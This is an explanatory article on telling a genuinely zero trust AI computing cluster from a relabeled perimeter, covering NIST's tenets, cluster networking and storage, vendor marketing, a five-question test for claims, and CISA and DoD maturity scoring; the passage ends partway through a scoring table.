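# Judging whether an AI compute environment is genuinely zero trust

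## What zero trust means and how an AI cluster is built

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which anyone or anything requesting a file, machine or service must prove its identity and have permission for that particular resource. Requests get no extra trust for coming from the right network, so the same rule applies to a request from the internet and one from the next rack. Perimeter security, the older approach, concentrates its checks at the network boundary and largely trusts whatever is inside, so an intruder who gets past the boundary once can then move from machine to machine with little to stop them.

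Companies that run or sell AI computing clusters often call them zero trust. The label can refer to a cluster that checks each request on the inside, or to a relabeled perimeter, a cluster whose checks stop at its boundary. The two look much the same from the outside, since both have a login page.

### The definition and its seven tenets

The standard definition of zero trust comes from *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It describes zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "least privilege per-request access decisions" on "a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means granting only the permission a task needs. Practitioners call viewing the network as compromised "assume breach", and they design and test the system as if an attacker already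 controls something inside it. The publication still heads the list of foundational documents in the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026).

A zero trust architecture, in NIST's usage, is an organization's plan for putting those ideas to work. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can buy zero trust in a box, and a product can at most supply a part of it. The plan should follow seven tenets, which in plain words come to this:

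1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource, and access rules cover all of them.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it travels. A request from inside the organization's own network must meet the requirements that a request from outside would.
3. Permission covers one session with one resource. It does not carry over to a different resource.
4. Policy works from current facts, such as who or what is asking, the state of the requesting machine and its recent behavior.
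5. The organization measures the security state of all its machines and takes none of them on faith.
6. Authentication (who is this?) and authorization (may they do this?) come before access, and the system keeps re-evaluating both while the access lasts.
7. The organization gathers as much information as it can about its machines, network and traffic, and uses it to tighten its defenses.

The tenets leave a lot of room for interpretation. Rose and colleagues call them an ideal and accept that a given organization may not fully implement all of them. The evaluation behind a session may have happened only "sometime recently". Repeat checks happen when policy calls for them, and policy may weigh usability and cost against security. An operator who reads the tenets legalistically could justify almost anything, so they work better as a list of questions than as a pass-or-fail test.

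### One request from start to finish

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues split the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

In one example, an employee with a company laptop wants to open a personnel database. A small program on the laptop, the agent, intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the request against the employee's role, the laptop's software and patch level, the sensitivity of the database, and reports of current attacks. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up a channel between the agent and a gateway directly in front of the database, for instance by giving both a session key. Encrypted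 data can then begin to flow. The administrator can close the channel later, after a time-out, a failed login or an alarm. The policy components communicate on a control plane, logically separate from the data plane that carries the work, so an ordinary machine has no direct access to the components that decide whether to grant its requests.

The engine may also take past requests into account. Suppose someone in personnel normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and one afternoon opens more than 100. An engine that evaluates each request separately may approve them all, because the employee is allowed to read the records, but one that also checks recent history can raise an alert.

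None of this helps if there is another way to reach the database. According to the same text, resources should therefore be reachable only through an enforcement point, and all business traffic should pass through at least one.

### How much lies behind the gate

Checking stops past the enforcement point. Rose and colleagues call the area behind it the implicit trust zone and compare it with an airport. Passengers are screened once, and then everyone in the boarding area, including crew and airport staff, is trusted. An enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own location, so the zone should be as small as possible. Much of the practical work of zero trust is moving enforcement points closer to what they protect.

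NIST's Zero Trust Architecture also allows a deployment model that puts the gateway at the boundary of an enclave, which may be an entire data center, with no gateways in front of the individual resources inside. The model is for systems that cannot have their own gateways, such as an old database that cannot communicate with one. The document acknowledges that the gateway may not be able to protect each resource individually, and that people may see resources they have no right to use. Yet elsewhere it tells designers not to treat the private network as an implicit trust zone, and to authenticate all connections and encrypt all traffic on it. These passages are in tension, so the operator of a cluster with one well-guarded entrance can cite the enclave model to support calling it zero trust, and a critic can cite the rule about private networks to dispute that.

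Zero trust varies in granularity, meaning how much of the system sits behind a single enforcement point. A cluster can satisfy the definition at its edge while everything inside trusts everything else. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the operator discloses it. A declared enclave is an implicit trust zone whose size and contents the operator openly states, so a customer can decide whether to put a valuable model there. A relabeled perimeter may have exactly the same wiring, but its operator lets the customer believe that the checks go further in. Having a perimeter is not in itself a problem, since Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to mix zero trust and perimeter security for an indefinite period.

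### The parts of an AI cluster

A hypothetical cluster has 1,024 nodes, or servers, each with eight GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic of AI). Four projects share its 8,192 GPUs. Project A wants to train a model on 64 nodes, or 512 GPUs, and save a 1 TB checkpoint, a snapshot of the model from which training can resume. The checkpoint is also what a thief would most want to steal.

If the front gate is the only enforcement point, the implicit trust zone is the whole cluster. An attacker who controls one node of project A's job can try to reach 1,023 others. Enforcement around each job would cut that number to 63. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from one compromised starting point, and grain size largely determines it.

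Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, divide a supercomputer into zones for access, management, computing and storage. AI clusters have the same basic layout. Users connect from outside to login nodes and submit their jobs there. The scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, runs on management servers and assigns jobs to nodes. Because it acts on behalf of every user, it has privileges that ordinary users lack, and an attacker who takes it over gains them. The GPU nodes do the computing. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, root (the administrator account with full privileges) on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. Any assessment should cover this risk.

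Programs such as the scheduler, monitoring tools and data-copying software also log in. Each uses a service account, and the credential it holds is a workload identity. Rose and colleagues point out that software may be allowed to log in with just a fixed key where a person would need a second factor. An attacker who obtains the key can impersonate the program.

An AI cluster has separate networks for different kinds of traffic. The chip maker NVIDIA distinguishes the front-end (north-south) network, which connects users and applications to the cluster, from the back-end (east-west) fabric, which connects the GPUs to one another at very high speed. Cloud providers already manage the front end with data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors that can enforce rules outside the host machine's control. Rules are harder to enforce on the back-end fabric because of how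 data moves on it.

In ordinary networking, the operating system handles each message, and firewalls and similar controls act at that point. This handling can become a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a survey of the networking behind language models. Fabrics therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card moves data directly between the memories of two nodes. GPUDirect RDMA also lets the card access GPU memory directly. These transfers may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Guo and colleagues note that the cluster then loses the kernel's protections.

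The remaining protection is the *rkey*, a key that a program issues when it opens a region of its memory to RDMA. Anyone who has the rkey and the memory address can read or write that region without further authentication. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes this as suitable for trusted clusters but risky in public clouds, where a leaked key could let one customer quickly read or corrupt another's data without being noticed. In this respect, a cluster whose four projects do not trust one another is more like a public cloud than a trusted cluster.

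Checks on a fabric are still possible. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer with a Slingshot fabric. A privileged service on each node, such as a scheduler plugin, records who may use the fabric and under which numeric label. A program can open an RDMA connection only if it matches one of those records. The network card then stamps the label on every outgoing packet. Switches with enforcement turned on forward a packet only to destinations with the same label, and the receiving card checks the label again. In NIST's vocabulary, the scheduler plugin is roughly a policy administrator, and the cards and switches are enforcement points. If every job has its own label, the implicit trust zone on the fabric shrinks to one job.

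Kubernetes' built-in network policies apply to ordinary internet-protocol traffic but not to RDMA. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues had to install modified drivers and libraries, because without them containers (packaged programs) on the same node would share the fabric devices and nothing would separate one tenant from another. An operator could show an auditor a complete and correct set of Kubernetes policies even though they don't apply to the cluster's fastest network. Labels also don't keep data confidential, which NIST's second tenet calls for in addition to proof of source. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025), which extends Slingshot's access records to containers, contrasts that approach with sRDMA, a research extension that adds encryption.

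Training data and checkpoints sit in shared storage, usually a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that many nodes can read and write at once. Guo and colleagues write that for most such systems, the operating system on the node that mounts the file system enforces the access rules. An attacker may already control that node. A rogue system that mounts the file system has complete control of all its data. On the example cluster, an attacker with root on one of project B's nodes might read project A's checkpoint without compromising any of project A's machines.

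Last, a management network lets administrators switch nodes on and off and install operating systems, whatever the nodes are running. An attacker who gets onto this network can replace the software that performs the other checks.

### One training job, and where a check could happen

Project A's job passes through eight moments, from the researcher's first connection to the saved file, at which the cluster could ask a question.

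1. *The researcher logs in.* This check can be very strong. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, built the access system for Isambard-AI, where a user needs multi-factor authentication and a signed certificate that soon expires, and then connects through a locked-down relay machine.
2. *The researcher submits the job.* The scheduler can check that this person belongs to project A, that project A may use 64 nodes, and that the program comes from an approved source.
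3. *The scheduler picks the nodes.* Before it hands them over, the cluster can check their firmware and clear out whatever the previous project left in GPU memory. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about what a machine is and which software it started, would come in here.
4. *The processes start,* typically one for each of the 512 GPUs. Each can receive a short-lived workload identity that names the job and the project. The simpler course is to run them all as the researcher.
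5. *The processes read the training data.* The storage servers can demand a credential from each node or job, or they can leave the matter to the nodes.
6. *The nodes connect over the back-end fabric* and exchange results for as long as training lasts. The fabric can check that both ends belong to the same job. Sixty-four nodes form 2,016 possible pairs. Across the whole cluster there are 523,776, and a fabric without internal checks permits every one of them.
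7. *Weeks go by.* The cluster can ask again whether the researcher still works on project A and whether the nodes are still in the condition in which they started.
8. *The job writes the checkpoint.* If the nodes share the work evenly, each sends about 16 GB to storage. One check can settle whether this job may write to project A's directory. The question of who may read the file comes up afresh every time someone opens it.

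A perimeter relabeled as zero trust does check users at login and when they submit a job, but every later step relies on the result of those checks. Rose and colleagues advise against assuming that a subject who has logged in once will make only valid requests afterwards, yet this is close to normal practice. Alam and colleagues write that supercomputers typically rely on a trusted network domain, inside which users get nearly the full speed of the hardware. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, find that authorization still depends on scheduler policy and file permissions.

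### Why office-style checks fit poorly

Clusters have decent reasons for ending up this way. Zero trust took shape around remote workers, personal devices and cloud services, where logging in again takes a few seconds. A three-week training job lasts as long as 63 consecutive eight-hour login sessions, and nobody is at the keyboard overnight to answer a prompt. Its heaviest traffic bypasses the operating system, where office security software monitors activity. All 64 nodes act under one identity, so a policy engine that checks only identity cannot distinguish a node controlled by an attacker from the other 63. If the engine cuts off a node by mistake, the others will usually stall too, because each training step needs results from all 64. Periodic checks may also come too late, since a 1 TB checkpoint can be copied out over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link in 20 seconds.

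NIST has begun to adapt its general advice to these conditions. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) tailored 60 of its standard security controls to high-performance computing, including AI training, with performance as an explicit concern. In the example cluster, the practical times to check are when a job starts and when it opens a connection or a file, because a delay of a few milliseconds at those points is negligible over three weeks of computing.

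## How the meaning of zero trust changed and how to test a vendor's claim

The term "zero trust" had been in use for ten years when NIST published its definition in 2020, and security companies had spent much of that time applying it to their products. An operator who calls a cluster zero trust may mean NIST's architecture or something much looser.

### From a network design to a slogan

The idea in its present form comes from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) attacked the old saying that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft center. Firewalls of the time had one port labeled "trusted" and another labeled "untrusted", but no one could tell which side deserved trust. Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings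 left in 2000, but a criminal ring kept downloading credit reports until 2002 with a laptop he had set up for them. They stole about 30,000 identities, and one of the bureaus' customers noticed the theft when the bureaus had not.

Kindervag proposed three rules for organizations, which were to secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, to give people the least privilege they need and enforce that limit strictly, and to inspect and log all traffic, inside the network as well as at its edge. He credited the Jericho Forum, an industry group, with the earlier idea of moving away from perimeter-based security.

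Two months later, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (Kindervag, 2010) turned the rules into a network design. Kindervag told readers that they couldn't "go out and simply buy a Zero Trust network". On the same page he proposed a new product category, the segmentation gateway, which would combine a firewall, intrusion prevention, access control and more in one fast device at the center of the network. He then listed five vendors, among them Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, whose products were "poised to function as segmentation gateways". He also advised customers to question their vendors about zero trust and to include it in every request for proposals, which gave vendors a strong reason to use the term. In *A QA on Zero Trust*, an interview on Palo Alto Networks' blog, he said that zero trust "relies on Uber-Firewalls". The design has therefore been confused with a product almost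 since it was published.

Forrester has a different explanation. Its early zero trust papers, which by 2011 covered phones and tablets (Kindervag, Wang and colleagues, *Applying Zero Trust To The Extended Enterprise*), stayed largely behind its paywall. In January 2022 Forrester wrote that for over a decade only its clients and "every security vendor in the world" had access to them, and that everyone else learned about zero trust from marketing.

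This is only partly convincing. Forrester's *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), a public submission sent to NIST in April of that year, sets out the three rules in nearly the original words. It calls the model both "proprietary" and "vendor neutral" and repeats the list of five vendors. Forrester also helped build the product market. DLT's *Building Zero Trust Security* (2020) reproduces a Forrester ranking of 14 vendors, in which the analysts wrote that organizations "can get real benefits from choosing a single vendor".

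In the 2022 post, Forrester tried to reclaim the term by defining zero trust as a model that "denies access to applications and data by default". Its three principles are that no entity is trusted by default, that access follows least privilege, and that monitoring is comprehensive. As the analysts noted, this definition is consistent with NIST's. Forrester kept the full report for clients, but the identity vendor Okta offers it in exchange for contact details. On its download page, *Forrester Report*, Okta complains that "marketing hype has co-opted the term".

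Vendors define zero trust differently, and the differences matter for a cluster. Virtualization Review's *After Vendor Hype, Forrester Publishes Its Own Definition of 'Zero Trust'* quotes the first three paid results from a web search. Akamai's definition centers on strict identity verification, and CrowdStrike's adds the security condition of whatever the user is connecting with. ExtraHop's includes dividing up the network and assuming that a breach has already happened. A perimeter defense relabeled as zero trust could plausibly meet Akamai's definition if it had a strict login, but it would fail ExtraHop's.

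A few months later, Gartner's *How to Decipher Zero Trust for Your Business* (May 2022) said that the term "is being abused" and that vendors apply it to products of every function to mean only "better" security. Gartner also thought that very few organizations could achieve zero trust from end to end. The security vendor Xcitium reprinted the note in its marketing.

### Three meanings in use

In its strictest sense, zero trust is the architecture NIST describes. A vendor's claim to have it is a claim about how the whole system decides who gets access to what, and verifying it requires looking at what happens between the machines inside.

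Zero trust can also mean a replacement for a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN gives a remote laptop an encrypted connection to the internal network, and the user can often reach much of that network. Zero trust network access (ZTNA) products connect the user to particular applications instead. According to Gartner's *Market Guide for Zero Trust Network Access*, a broker gives only named users access to the applications and hides the applications from everyone else. Gartner adds that these products started out primarily as VPN replacements.

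A ZTNA product is often a real improvement, but on an AI cluster it covers little more than the researcher's login, the first of the eight steps in project A's training job. If the "application" behind the broker is a login node, the product does not control which of the 1,024 nodes the job can reach afterwards. Even at login the gain may be modest. Henry Cheung's *Evaluating Zero Trust Network Access*, which the training institute SANS lists, compared a VPN with an identity-aware proxy in a lab and found that they performed alike on identity because both relied on the same identity provider.

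Finally, zero trust can be a product label with no fixed meaning. Morey Haber, chief security advisor at the security vendor BeyondTrust, says in Network World's *Zero trust isn't broken, but most companies are doing it wrong* (2026) that he has yet to see a remote-access product that delivers more than 10 to 15 percent of the required controls. The figure is his impression rather than a measurement, though a vendor's employee has little reason to understate it.

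Installing a remote-access product labeled "zero trust" does not justify an operator's claim that the entire cluster is a zero trust architecture.

### Flaws in three access products

In August 2025, at the hacker conference DEF CON 33, two researchers from the British security firm AmberWolf presented an attack on zero trust access products from Check Point, Netskope and Zscaler. *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (Cash and Warren, 2025) concluded that the products inherit old VPN weaknesses and add new ones that come with cloud services. The work took seven months, according to *Is Zero Trust Canceled?*, a reply by Forrester analysts.

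The researchers found ways to impersonate users, bypass login and device checks, and gain higher privileges on a user's own machine. They also gained access to a server that held customers' logs and authentication material, and showed that a malicious server could run code on computers that connected to it. A press report that CISO2CISO republished describes complete authentication bypasses in all three vendors' platforms. AmberWolf's work showed that an attack on thousands of VPNs would have been possible. As Forrester points out, AmberWolf did not carry one out, although the talk's subtitle promised a break-in to "thousands of cloud-based VPNs with one bug".

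Forrester's analysts called "total bust" overblown. They wrote that the flaws were of the same kinds found in other software, and that defective steel doesn't discredit the principles of skyscraper design. They also saw an advantage in cloud delivery. Zscaler fixed the flaw reported to it the same day, although the flaw briefly returned several days later. Fixing a flaw in equipment on customers' premises can require hundreds or thousands of organizations to act. But the analysts conceded that the flaws "highlight lingering implicit trust", since customers depend on these products to enforce policy and to be mostly free of serious bugs. Network World quotes AmberWolf's Richard Warren making much the same point more sharply, saying that customers were "putting a lot of trust into these vendors".

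Forrester is right that a bug in a product that enforces a rule is not an argument against the rule. Under "assume breach", designers should already expect any component to fail. But if every break-in counts only against a product, no evidence could ever show that the architecture doesn't work.

A fairer test is how far an attacker gets after the access product fails. Suppose a flaw in that product lets an outsider impersonate a researcher on project A. The attacker gets project A's files whether or not the environment is zero trust. If the scheduler, the fabric and the storage servers each make their own checks, the damage should stop there. If the product is only a relabeled perimeter, the attacker can then try to access all 1,024 nodes.

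If the outsider instead impersonates an administrator, the internal checks may let the attacker through because they rely on the same false identity. Zero trust reduces the number of components that everyone has to trust, but the identity provider and the policy engine are still among them, and a flaw in either can affect everything that depends on it. AmberWolf's research does count against an architecture that relies on one vendor's cloud service in this role for every system, with no independent check on that service.

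The research is much less useful for telling a zero trust cluster from a relabeled perimeter, because AmberWolf looked for bugs and a perimeter can be free of them. Carstensen examined whether such products follow zero trust principles at all, which is closer to the buyer's question. He tested five leading products hands-on against criteria from NIST and other US government guidance, and concluded that many fall short of their marketing. Design gaps of this kind remain even after the vendor has fixed every bug.

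### Five questions that make a claim testable

Kindervag's advice to grill vendors still holds, but the buyer needs to know what to ask. Forrester's *Zero Trust Is Not A Security Solution; It's A Strategy* recommends asking where a product fits in the firm's own framework. An answer such as "networks" or "devices" puts the product in a category. It doesn't give a tester anything to prove wrong. These five questions do:

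1. *Whom does the operator distrust?* The answer should name people or programs, such as outsiders, other customers, a project's own researchers or the operator's administrators. "Everyone" sounds rigorous but can't be true, since somebody has to run the policy engine.
2. *Which resource is off limits to them?* Project A's checkpoint is a resource that a tester can try to read. "The AI pipeline" isn't.
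3. *Where does enforcement happen?* The answer should identify the component that can refuse a request, and the routes that pass through it. Kindervag compared virtual LANs, a common way to divide a network, to the yellow line on a road, because traffic is supposed to stay on its own side but nothing stops it from crossing.
4. *What does the attacker already control?* It could be a stolen password, one container, root on a node or an administrator's account. If the answer is "nothing inside the cluster", the claim describes a perimeter, however modern the equipment.
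5. *What does the claim leave out?* Every real system has exclusions, and a claim without any is usually unfinished. An operator who lists them has gone most of the way to declaring an enclave.

An operator of the example cluster might answer in two sentences: "A project B researcher who has root on a project B node cannot read project A's checkpoint, because the storage servers require a credential that belongs to project A's job. This does not cover anyone who controls the scheduler or the management network." A tester can, with permission, take over a project B node and try to read the checkpoint, and a single success would disprove the claim.

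An operator that relies on perimeter security can also fill in the form: "A person without an account cannot reach the login nodes, because the access broker refuses the connection. We assume that the attacker controls nothing inside, and we make no claim about traffic between nodes." This claim is honest and testable, and no customer would mistake it for a claim of enforcement inside the cluster.

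### The form applied to NVIDIA's BlueField

BlueField is NVIDIA's line of DPUs. In January 2026 Ozery, in *NVIDIA BlueField-Powered Cybersecurity and Acceleration Arrive on NVIDIA Enterprise AI Factory*, announced that the company had added BlueField's security functions to a design for corporate AI clusters, together with software from nine partners. The announcement contains the sentence that BlueField "delivers zero-trust, hardware-accelerated security" at the speed and scale of AI workloads. With nothing but the announcement to go on, the form looks like this:

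| Question | What the announcement offers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the operator distrust? | "Isolation between AI workloads" hints that one workload may threaten another, but no person or program appears by name | Blank |
| Which resource is off limits? | AI data, "enterprise AI infrastructure" and the "entire AI pipeline" | Too broad to test |
| Where does enforcement happen? | On a dedicated processor, apart from the CPUs and GPUs | Partly filled |
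| What does the attacker already control? | No statement | Blank |
| What does the claim leave out? | No statement | Blank |

The enforcement entry has some substance. Moving security functions off the host makes most sense if an attacker might control the host, so a sympathetic reader could guess the answer to the fourth question. But Ozery doesn't state it, and a guess is a poor basis for a contract. He also doesn't specify which traffic passes through the card, and on the example cluster it matters a great deal whether back-end fabric traffic does.

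Some of the security that vendors offer is monitoring. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus software, for example, supplies "runtime visibility and threat detection". This is useful, but detecting a request does not block it. A thief can copy project A's checkpoint in seconds, so an alert may well arrive after the theft.

The same announcement applies the label to two partner products. Fortinet's virtual firewall provides "zero-trust segmentation", and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS is for "enforcing zero-trust, AI runtime protection". Both companies were on Kindervag's list in 2010. A network card, a firewall and a runtime protection product do different jobs, so a buyer can't tell from the shared label which threats each one stops.

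A buyer who has only the announcement can't design a test that BlueField could fail. That doesn't show BlueField is weak, because announcements are short and technical documents may fill in what is missing. A testable version of the claim might read, "A customer with root on a node cannot change or switch off the network rules that the node's BlueField card enforces." Even if true, this claim would not cover traffic on any other card.

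### The case for using the term loosely

Vendors can answer that somebody has to make the parts of an architecture. Forrester partly agrees, writing that vendors "enable Zero Trust; they are not Zero Trust itself". That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Forrester (2025) ranked ten vendors' "Zero Trust platforms" while reminding readers that zero trust is "a strategy, not a product". Forrester based the scores on a vendor questionnaire, briefings with demonstrations, and interviews with up to three customers per vendor, and doesn't list any attempt to break in.

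The argument about parts is sound, but it supports a smaller claim than vendors tend to make. It justifies "This card enforces network rules outside the host's control" but not "Delivers zero-trust security," because that result depends on components the vendor may not supply. For example, a card can enforce its rules perfectly while the storage servers send project A's checkpoint to any node that requests it. A vendor who relies on this argument should name the part and tell the buyer what else the system needs.

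The other defense is that a popular label persuades executives to pay for work that security staff wanted to do anyway. Kindervag suggested in his first paper that budgets for ordinary security upgrades "may well be more attractive and effective" under the zero trust concept. In 2018, an attendee at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show, told a Forrester analyst that zero trust was a buzzword. The analyst replied in *OK, Zero Trust Is An RSA Buzzword* that this was fine for now because the buzz got vendors and customers asking questions. He warned, though, that the term would become mere "marketology" if the industry used it only to sell equipment.

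Survey evidence gives this defense some support, since it suggests that zero trust's reputation gets projects started. Gartner (2024) reported that 63 percent of organizations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. Its survey covered 303 security leaders whose organizations had begun implementing one or planned to, and 56 percent of them said the main reason was that zero trust is cited as a best practice.

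The projects' results are less impressive. Gartner analyst John Watts said they typically cover half or less of an organization's environment and reduce its overall risk by a quarter or less. Only 16 percent of survey respondents expected to cover three quarters or more of their environment, and 35 percent had experienced a failure that disrupted the work. RTInsights' *Zero Trust Is Not a Product You Buy* attributes to Gartner a prediction that 30 percent of organizations will abandon their zero trust initiatives by 2028. The survey also can't show that the zero trust label made anyone safer, because it doesn't compare these projects with similar work done without the label.

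Teams may also apply the label to projects that aren't zero trust in order to get funding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Protection is the Heart of Zero Trust, Forrester Reports* asks security teams which of their zero trust initiatives are real and which are "just seeking a budget home". SecurityWeek observes that a US executive order told federal agencies to move toward zero trust without defining how. Relabeling an existing project is an easy way to comply with such an order.

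Partial coverage is not wrong in itself, and Watts calls scope the most critical decision in a zero trust strategy. But a buyer should assume an unqualified claim describes partial coverage until the operator says otherwise. An operator can truthfully report a zero trust program that covers staff laptops, the office network and the cluster's login page but none of its 8,192 GPUs.

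## What maturity scores measure and what they miss

Operators often report this kind of partial progress as a maturity score. A maturity model grades an organization's security practices by stages, and the people who apply it work largely from plans, questionnaires and lists of finished tasks. A buyer who hears that a cluster is "at the Advanced stage" learns something about its operator's security program, but the grade may not depend on whether a project B node can open project A's checkpoint.

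### CISA's five pillars and four stages

US civilian agencies grade themselves with the Zero Trust Maturity Model from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Version 2.0 replaced the 2021 original in April 2023 (CISA, 2023).

The model has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three capabilities apply to all five: visibility and analytics (recording and studying what happens), automation and orchestration (letting software carry out security decisions), and governance (setting and enforcing policies). Each pillar consists of functions, such as encrypting network traffic, and an agency determines whether it is at the Traditional, Initial, Advanced or Optimal stage for each function. CISA added the Initial stage in version 2.0 because organizations start from different points.

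Version 2.0 still appears to be the latest. No version 3 had surfaced by early December 2026, and NSA's January 2026 primer lists version 2.0 among the foundational documents, though with the wrong date.

Access management, a function in the identity pillar, shows how the stages differ. CMS's *Zero Trust Maturity Model, Version 2* (2023), a guide for staff at the US agency that runs Medicare, places a system that grants access by role at Traditional or Initial. At Advanced, access covers one session and is limited by both what people can do and what they can open. At Optimal, an automated system also considers who is acting and weighs risk signals from several sources, so a role alone is not enough to get access. On the example cluster, a rule that members of project A may always open all of its files would belong to the first two stages. Permission that covers one training run and one dataset,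 and ends with the job, would be closer to Advanced.

The network pillar has seven functions. Four are specific to it (segmentation, traffic management, encryption and resilience), and the other three are the cross-cutting capabilities applied to networks. Segmentation matters most for telling the two kinds of cluster apart. According to CMS, version 2.0 relies less on the popular term "micro-segmentation" and more on the phrase "service-specific interconnections", which means boundaries run between individual applications or services rather than around whole systems, as they did in earlier practice.

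For the example cluster, a fabric that lets any node connect to any other would reasonably rank at the bottom of this function. A fabric that gives each job its own label, as Isambard-AI's hardware allows, would rank well above it, because a connection then exists only where a particular job needs one.

The guide also warns that CISA wrote the model for whole agencies, so some functions are only partly relevant to a team responsible for a single system. This is a serious limitation for an AI cluster, which inherits the company-wide grade even if nobody examined the cluster itself. CMS gathered its own information through a "data call", in which teams answered questions about their systems. Honest answers can still omit anything the team didn't think of as a network.

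### The Defense Department's 152 activities

The US Department of Defense measures zero trust by counting tasks. Its scheme has 152 activities, of which 91 make up the "target" level and the other 61 the "advanced" level. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) explains that the target level is the minimum for the department's unclassified and secret networks and is due by September 30, 2027, the end of the fiscal year. The deadline for the advanced level is fiscal 2032.

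In January 2026, NSA published a set of guidelines that sort the 91 target-level activities into three phases. It released the last two guidelines at the end of the month (NSA, 2026).

| Phase | Activities | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 14 | Find out what data, applications, machines, users and programs exist |
| Phase One | 36 | Refine the environment into a secure base |
| Phase Two | 41 | Begin to integrate the main zero trust tools |

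The primer calls the phases "not doctrinal", and organizations may adapt them to their circumstances. An operator who has "finished Phase One" has probably completed 50 of the 91 activities, but a buyer would have to ask which ones. Even Phase Two, which completes the target level, only begins the integration. Phases Three and Four contain the advanced activities, and NSA has said only that it may write guidelines for them later.

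The activities fall under seven pillars. At target level the data pillar has 17, devices 14, users 13, automation 13, applications 12 and visibility 12. The network pillar has the fewest, with 10, and one of those is about dividing up military bases. Reaching the target level requires all 91 activities, which is stricter than requiring a high average, but progress reports before that point can mislead. An organization that had done everything except the network activities could truthfully report 81 out of 91, or 89 percent.

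The target level leaves out some things that people associate with zero trust. The continuous authentication capability, for example, contains four activities, and only the first two, single and periodic authentication, are on the target list. This does not conflict with NIST's tenets, which leave the timing of repeat checks to policy, but it means that reaching the target level does not guarantee a buyer that the system continuously re-checks its users.

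Judging by their titles, at least a dozen of the 91 activities consist of putting a tool in place, but a tool can be in place and do very little. In November 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, asked an audience whether any of them had operated a zero trust environment, where someone has to configure all the firewalls, enforcement points and network segments. He called it "non-trivial" and said the military has to train people for it, according to Harper (2026) in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*.

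### One activity, its outcome and the cluster

Activity 1.7.1, "Deny User by Default Policy", is the only activity under the Least Privileged Access capability in the list that the Defense Department (DoD) issues to its organizations. Each application's owner works out which roles and attributes ordinary and privileged users need. The organization audits privileged access and removes it when nobody needs it any more. The stated outcome is that people get "the absolute minimum access required" for their routine, legitimate tasks. Users can then reach only the data, applications, machines and services they are authorized to use, and only for a set time.

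The operator of the example cluster could set the login system to refuse by default, have each project's owner write down the necessary roles, and mark the activity as done. A project B researcher who then asked for project A's directory from a login node would be refused. But if the storage servers leave permission checks to the nodes, someone with root on a project B node could still read project A's checkpoint, so the operator would have completed the activity without achieving the outcome.

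The outcome is the more useful half for a buyer, because a tester can try to violate it. But it doesn't specify which network it means by "users on the network", or whether a training process that runs under a workload identity counts as a user.

DoD's revised list adds an "Activity Endstate" to the target-level activities because the first version, from January 2023, had prompted questions from the department's own organizations about what each activity should accomplish. It also adds a responsibility column because organizations could not tell which parts were theirs and which belonged to headquarters.

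A larger revision is overdue. The 152 activities come from an October 2022 strategy, and the Pentagon has been preparing version 2.0. Randy Resnick, a senior official in the Pentagon's zero trust office, predicted that the new strategy would be out by December 2025 or January 2026, according to MeriTalk. In December 2025, he told a DefenseScoop conference that it would be out around March 2026. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and the 2027 deadline still stands.

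Version 2.0 is supposed to cover weapons, internet-connected devices and operational technology, which is the equipment that controls physical systems such as water and power. The department already has a separate list for operational technology, with 84 target and 21 advanced outcomes, because shutting off a water supply to stop an intruder may cause the harm the intruder intended. A score for an AI data center's computers leaves out the operational technology that controls its power and cooling.

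### Why an average hides the fabric

Users of CISA's maturity model sometimes number its named stages from 1 (Traditional) to 4 (Optimal) and average the pillars to get a single score. CISA presents maturity separately for each pillar and doesn't tell users to calculate an average.

Suppose the operator of the example cluster averages the pillar scores anyway. Identity gets a 4 because the login system is excellent, and the other four pillars get a 3 each, so the average is 3.2. To grade networks, the team examined the front-end network, with its firewalls and Kubernetes policies, but forgot the back-end fabric, where any of the 1,024 nodes can connect to any other.

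An engineer then points out the omission, and the team regrades networks as a 1. The average falls to 2.8, which still rounds to Advanced. The table also includes a second cluster, run by someone else, with no excellent or terrible pillars.

| Pillar | Example cluster, fabric forgotten | Example cluster, fabric included | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Devices | 3 | 3 | 3 |
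| Networks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Applications and workloads | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Lowest | 3 | 1 | 2 |

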